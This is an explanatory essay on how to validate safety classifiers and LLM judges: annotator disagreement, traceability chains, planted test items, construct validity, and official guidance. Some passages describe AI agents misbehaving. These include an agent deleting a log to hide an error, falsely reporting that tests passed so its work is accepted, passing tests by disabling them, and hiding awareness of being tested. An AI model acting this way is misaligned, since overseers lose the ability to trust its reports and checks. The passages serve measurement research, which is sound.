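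Group labels could also turn into stereotypes. Gordon and colleagues predict each person's opinion rather than one opinion per group, so people in the same group can disagree. But the jurors' votes are still predictions, and could be wrong on a kind of content that none of them labelled. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes other models of individual annotators, including one that predicts each person's rating and measures uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. That measure could help a developer decide which items to show to real people.

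Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the classifier flags whatever any group considers unsafe. This protects groups that find the majority too lenient, but it doesn't help groups that find it too strict, such as speakers of a dialect that other annotators mistake for abuse, because extra rules can only add flags. Each added group may also increase the number of replies that most people would consider wrongly blocked.

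### When one person would accept two answers

Votes, percentages and juries usually start from one answer per person. But an annotator may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a sarcastic joke, and choose one only because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. They compared forced choice, in which a rater selects one answer, with response sets, in which a rater selects every answer that seems reasonable.

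In this made-up example, people think that 10 of 100 responses are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly not, and 30 could be either. When forced to choose, they answer "not toxic" for those 30. Judge A interprets all 100 responses exactly as people do, but answers "toxic" for the ambiguous ones. Judge B treats all 30 ambiguous responses as clearly not toxic and also misses five of the ten toxic ones.

| Agreement with people | Judge A | Judge B |
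|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose one answer | 70% | 95% |
| On whether "toxic" is a reasonable answer | 100% | 65% |

A developer who relied on forced choices would pick Judge B, even though Judge A interprets the responses better. But choosing Judge A helps only if the developer also collects its response sets when using it. If the software requested a single answer, Judge A would still flag all 30 ambiguous responses.

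Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models as judges. Most tasks concerned qualities such as fluency and factual consistency, but they also included toxicity. The judges that looked best on forced choices were as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets at making the same filtering decisions as people or estimating how common a property was.

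*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the preprint of the same study, gives details for eight of the judges. Each judge rated every item ten times in both formats. When a judge answered "not fluent" on one fluency task, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. On the same task, a common forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts.

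The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They tried a range of assumptions based on how the language models behaved. The results therefore show how bad a developer's choice of judge could be, but not how often developers choose the wrong one.

The simplest remedy is to specify the task fully, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which annotators mark every answer they accept. For each answer, the share of annotators who accept it is then compared with the share of the judge's repeated ratings that accept it. Response sets take annotators more effort, but they may not need to relabel everything. In the simulations, 100 items with both a single-answer rating and a response set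 were enough to select judges almost as well as response sets for every item.

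## Is there any standard beyond human judgement?

Majority votes, expert rulings, juries and response sets all take people's answers as the reference. A laboratory can check a brass weight against a more accurate one, and that one against one more accurate still. For labels such as "harmful" or "deceptive", the highest standard is a written policy and the people who apply it, although some substitutes for human judgement can settle particular questions.

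### Where the chain of comparisons ends

A measurement result has metrological traceability if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. Under the definition NIST uses, each calibration contributes to the uncertainty of the result.

Suppose a calibration laboratory compares a brass weight with a more accurate weight, which a national institute has compared with its own standard. The institute traces that standard to the kilogram, which has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant since 2019. If the three steps have uncertainties of 3, 0.4 and 0.05 milligrams, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 0.4² + 0.05²), or about 3.03 milligrams. NIST warns that traceability alone doesn't make a result fit for its purpose. An uncertainty of 3 milligrams hardly matters when weighing flour but is far too large for a 2-milligram dose of a drug.

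Chemists use certified reference materials in much the same way. A producer might grind fish into a fine powder, check that every jar contains the same concentration of lead and that the powder remains stable, and issue a certificate with the concentration, its uncertainty and its traceability. Any laboratory can then test its instrument on a jar.

A developer can document a similar chain for a guard model. Suppose annotators agree with policy specialists on 95% of items, a language-model judge agrees with the annotators on 92%, and a guard model trained on the judge's labels agrees with the judge on 93%. If the disagreements are independent, the guard agrees with the specialists on

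(1 + 0.90 × 0.84 × 0.86) / 2 = 82.5%

of items, where each factor is twice an agreement rate minus one. If the disagreements are related, the figure could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so the developer should also compare the guard with the specialists directly.

The only standard for checking the specialists' labels is the policy, which records the developer's decisions. Comparing that policy with a better one can't show that a ban on quoting slurs in lessons is too strict in the way that comparing a brass weight with a more accurate one can show that it is 2 milligrams too heavy.

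### Quantities that rest on a convention

A measured rate of harmful replies can depend on human judgement without being arbitrary. Industry and medicine rely on several quantities that exist only because people agreed on a procedure.

| Quantity | Procedure | Shared reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell C hardness | Press a diamond cone into metal under set loads and measure the lasting depth | Certified steel blocks |
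| Research octane number | Burn a fuel in a standard engine and compare its knocking with that of known blends | Blends of isooctane (100) and heptane (0) |
| International units of a biological medicine | Compare the medicine's effect with that of a reference batch | Ampoules from a World Health Organization standard |

On the Rockwell C scale, every 0.002 millimetres of depth takes one point off 100, so a dent of 0.08 millimetres means a hardness of 60. The 0.002 step is a convention, but once engineers have agreed on it, a laboratory that reports 65 for that dent is wrong. The result can even be traceable, because NIST's *GMP 13*, a guide for calibration laboratories, allows a measurement procedure to be the reference at the end of the traceability chain.

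A safety label could be a harmless convention, like an octane rating, which is defined by measurements on a standard test engine. An industry group could publish one policy, one annotator training course and one rule for combining votes, and define the "unsafe rate" as the result. It could even replace the annotators with a fixed open-weight model and prompt. That judge would have no bias by definition, because its labels would be the standard.

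An unsafe rate fixed by definition would still have to help predict harm to be useful. Drivers care about octane numbers because they help to predict engine knock, and engineers care about hardness because it helps to predict wear. A reproducible unsafe rate unrelated to actual harm would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

### What safety labels lack

Most developers write their own policies and revise them, so there is no fixed procedure. Shared samples would be easier to provide than a fixed procedure. Transcripts are in some ways better than physical reference materials such as powdered fish, because every copy is identical and none spoil. However, a developer can train a classifier on published transcripts until its score on them means little.

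Keeping the items secret avoids this. NIST does so in AITE, a programme launched in July 2026 to test models on data their developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The programme does not yet supply safety labels. Its initial focus is image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

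Laboratories also check one another by measuring the same sample. If ten teams applied one policy to the same 500 transcripts and reported unsafe rates from 8% to 19%, the spread would have to come from differences between the teams. Without such a test, readers cannot tell from one team's published rate what another team would have found.

Government institutes came close to this in the ten-language exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, but each institute labelled only its own languages, and they did not work independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records that Singapore ran the models on its own platform, wrote the annotation guide and led the analysis, while Kenya annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the section on them.

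In a pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran tests on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. A later exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges, and France and Korea ran their own variations of the tests. Both are useful checks on methods, but neither measures how much independent teams differ when they label the same responses.

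Independent replication is scarce elsewhere in AI evaluation too. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, 52 of which came from one programme, in which the evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Costa chose the findings for a particular analysis, so the share may be lower across the whole field.

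Costa also compared METR's results for seven systems before and after a revision of the test. When task length doubled on the old version, it increased about 2.3 times on the new one, so adding or multiplying by a constant would not convert old results into new ones. When a reference batch of a medicine runs low, laboratories test the old and new batches side by side to keep the unit the same. Costa recommends a similar overlap for AI tests, and estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple conversion would require testing roughly 23 to 31 systems on both versions.

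### Making items with a known answer

Evaluators can avoid asking people for labels by creating items whose labels they already know. For example, they might take a harmless record of an agent's work and insert one step in which the agent deletes a log to hide an error. The original tests for false alarms, and the altered copy, which is otherwise identical, tests for misses.

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT a verified set of chemistry laboratory results and five versions with planted errors. ChatGPT caught three of the five when asked for a routine evaluation. It caught the other two after Lavinda added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

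Three detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The two later detections are weaker evidence because the hint revealed that there was an error, and the model also raised speculative concerns about the verified results. Three of the altered versions differed from the original in more than the planted fact, so the model may have reacted to the other changes. Correct detection also didn't guarantee a correct repair, since in one case the model noticed that the units were wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on them.

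Building a known answer into a whole model is harder, because instructions or training can give a model a tendency but don't determine what it does in each conversation. In Anthropic's tests of Bloom, a model with hidden instructions to promote itself did so about as often as the normal model. The evaluator knows which model produced a transcript, but somebody still has to decide whether the behaviour appears in it.

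Constructed items can also be unrepresentative, a problem medical laboratories know well. A reference material is "commutable" if measurement methods respond to it as they do to real patient samples. Processing can make a material non-commutable, so that two instruments agree on it but disagree on patients' blood. Planted misbehaviour may likewise differ from natural misbehaviour, for instance because its writer made it too obvious. If a classifier with no false alarms catches 96% of planted cases but only 48% of natural ones, dividing its flag rate by 0.96 gives half the true rate of misbehaviour.

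Tests with planted cases are more informative when the classifier fails. If it misses blatant planted cases, it will probably miss subtle natural ones, but if it catches them, its detection rate on natural cases is still unknown. Natural cases that people find by other means, such as incident reports, can help show how realistic the planted ones are.

### Outcomes and expert panels

Some labels have parts that anyone can check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a server's records show whether an agent deleted a file. A developer can therefore split "the agent deleted data without permission" into two questions: whether the server's records show a deletion, and whether the user's request allowed it under the policy. Only the second question requires human judgement.

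Automatic checks can fail too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), warns that models sometimes pass tests by disabling them or by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Many harms also cannot be checked by trying them out. For example, it would be too dangerous to follow a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent to see whether they work.

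For such questions, developers turn to experts, who can recognise errors that other annotators would miss, but the experts' agreement still needs measuring. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists using the same guidelines and transcripts reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist served as the reference.

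*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends resolving disagreements only on criteria with a definite answer, such as whether a medical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care. Disagreement is worth keeping on other criteria, such as whether the note is complete enough.

### What a transcript can't show

Suppose an agent reports that a program passed its tests when it failed them. The agent might have misread the output, or it might have misled the user to get the task accepted. The transcript could be identical in both cases. If ten annotators all labelled the transcript "deceptive", their perfect agreement would still give the developer no evidence about the agent's intent.

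An experiment can provide a partial standard for whether an agent's false reports are intentional. Suppose the agent makes a false report about its work in 24 of 100 runs when the user will reject failed work, and in 3 of 100 runs when failure has no consequences. Careless misreading should be about equally common in both conditions, so roughly 21 of the 24 false reports seem to depend on what the agent stands to gain. The experiment doesn't identify which 21, so it can't supply labels for training or testing a classifier on single transcripts. This interpretation also holds only if changing the stakes doesn't make the output harder or easier to read, and if responding to incentives is what we mean by intent.

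The same difficulty arises in measuring whether a model suspects that it is being tested. NAAIMES notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this awareness is an open problem. A classifier can find transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, and people can check those verdicts. But the share of transcripts it finds measures how often models mention their suspicion, which may be very different from how often they have it.

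Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. To learn which activations accompany deception, however, they need examples of deception, and these usually come from models that were told or trained to deceive. Commutability is again in question, because the same pattern may not appear when a model deceives without being told to.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly. They call the idea they want to measure a construct, and they ask whether a measurement has construct validity, meaning that it captures the construct.

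Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, compare a person's height with socioeconomic status. Even measuring height involves some decisions, such as whether to include hair or how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair. Once those are made, averaging repeated readings reduces the ruler's random error. Socioeconomic status has to be inferred from indicators such as income, education and occupation. Measuring someone's income repeatedly and accurately would not show whether income is a good proxy for status.

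Jacobs and Wallach also discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A tool could predict arrests perfectly and still give a misleading picture of crime if police arrest some groups more readily than others. Similarly, a safety classifier could match its reference labels perfectly even if those labels measure rudeness instead of harm.

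Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply this thinking to AI with a framework of four levels. For text that demeans a social group, these are:

1. The background concept, which includes everything people might mean by "demeaning".
2. The systematised concept, an explicit definition. It might list the groups and patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals.
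3. The measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and rules for adding up the counts.
4. The measurements themselves.

Checking a classifier against human labels mostly tests how well the classifier and the annotators apply a definition. In Wallach and colleagues' example, people with disabilities might point out that the definition omits the common pattern of calling them "inspirational". Annotators and a classifier could agree on every item and all miss this pattern because the definition leaves it out. Separating the definition from the process of applying it also lets people who know nothing about machine learning challenge the definition without reading code or prompts.

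Wallach and colleagues call validation against labelled data "a single, very narrow definition of validity" and describe seven kinds of evidence. The questions below apply these to a judge that scores deception by AI agents.

| Validity | Question about the deception judge |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and prompt look reasonable? |
| Content | Does the definition cover misleading omissions as well as false statements? |
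| Convergent | Do the scores resemble those from another, already validated measure of deception? |
| Discriminant | Does the judge give low scores to honest mistakes? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores confirm what we already know, for example that models told to deceive do so more often? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict anything outside the transcript, such as complaints from users who were misled? |
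| Consequential | What happens when developers train models to get lower scores? |

Discriminant validity is easy to test, and the results are often informative. If the judge flags 60 of 100 honest mistakes as deception, it is largely measuring inaccuracy. Convergent validity is harder to establish because a validated measure of deception may not exist, and a second language model may agree with the judge only because both make the same mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies a similar list to language-model judges in general.

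The framework sets no threshold for validity. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much is enough, and say only that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence. A developer could also present seven weak pieces of evidence as a strong case. Still, a comparison with human labels can't reveal a bad definition at all, so even imperfect evidence of these other kinds adds something.

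### Metrology or social science?

Other researchers want AI evaluation to borrow more from physical measurement. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal theory with standard definitions and scales, so that results from different groups can be compared. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety, also includes metrology, the science of measurement, for assessing AI's risks.

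Perrier argues that if scores show only an order, any relabelling that keeps the order is equally legitimate. This applies to any judge that scores severity. Suppose model A's two responses score 1 and 5 for harm, and model B's score 3 and 4. Model B has the worse average, 3.5 against 3. If the top score were 8 instead of 5, the order of the responses would be the same, but model A would have the worse average, 4.5 against 3.5. An analyst who reports averages therefore needs a reason to believe that the steps between scores have meaningful sizes.

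The disagreement with Wallach and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Perrier would use metrology for physical quantities such as a chip's power consumption, and suggests that behaviour such as scheming is more like what psychologists measure. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, credit metrology with methods for combining random and systematic errors into a statement of uncertainty. They also argue that tests of a model's immediate output can't show what happens when people use it, and call for more testing in real settings.

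Metrology offers the more immediate improvements for safety classifiers, such as shared samples and comparisons between teams, because developers can adopt them without settling what harm is. These would show whether teams can apply a definition consistently, but only the methods from social science address whether the definition is a good one.

### What official bodies say

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) addresses a narrower problem. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 80%, with no uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample of a larger population, its estimated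 accuracy on that population is also 80%, but with a margin of about ±8 points. The same distinction applies to a judge's agreement with a reference set.

The report also recommends a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often gave narrower intervals than the usual methods, though it requires more assumptions. Unusual difficulty estimates can also point to faulty questions. But the method was tested on benchmarks that already had answer keys, and it doesn't determine which content should be labelled "harmful".

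NIST has also drafted practices for running automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The NAAIMES guidance, completed that July, builds on the draft. Under this guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure, consider construct validity, and validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The guidance mainly covers what models can do, and excludes tests of how they tend to behave and of their safeguards, which are the main uses of safety classifiers.

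European rules require evidence of validity but don't fully specify how to obtain it. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods together with metrology bodies. The article sets no numerical threshold and names no reference set. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards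 were late.
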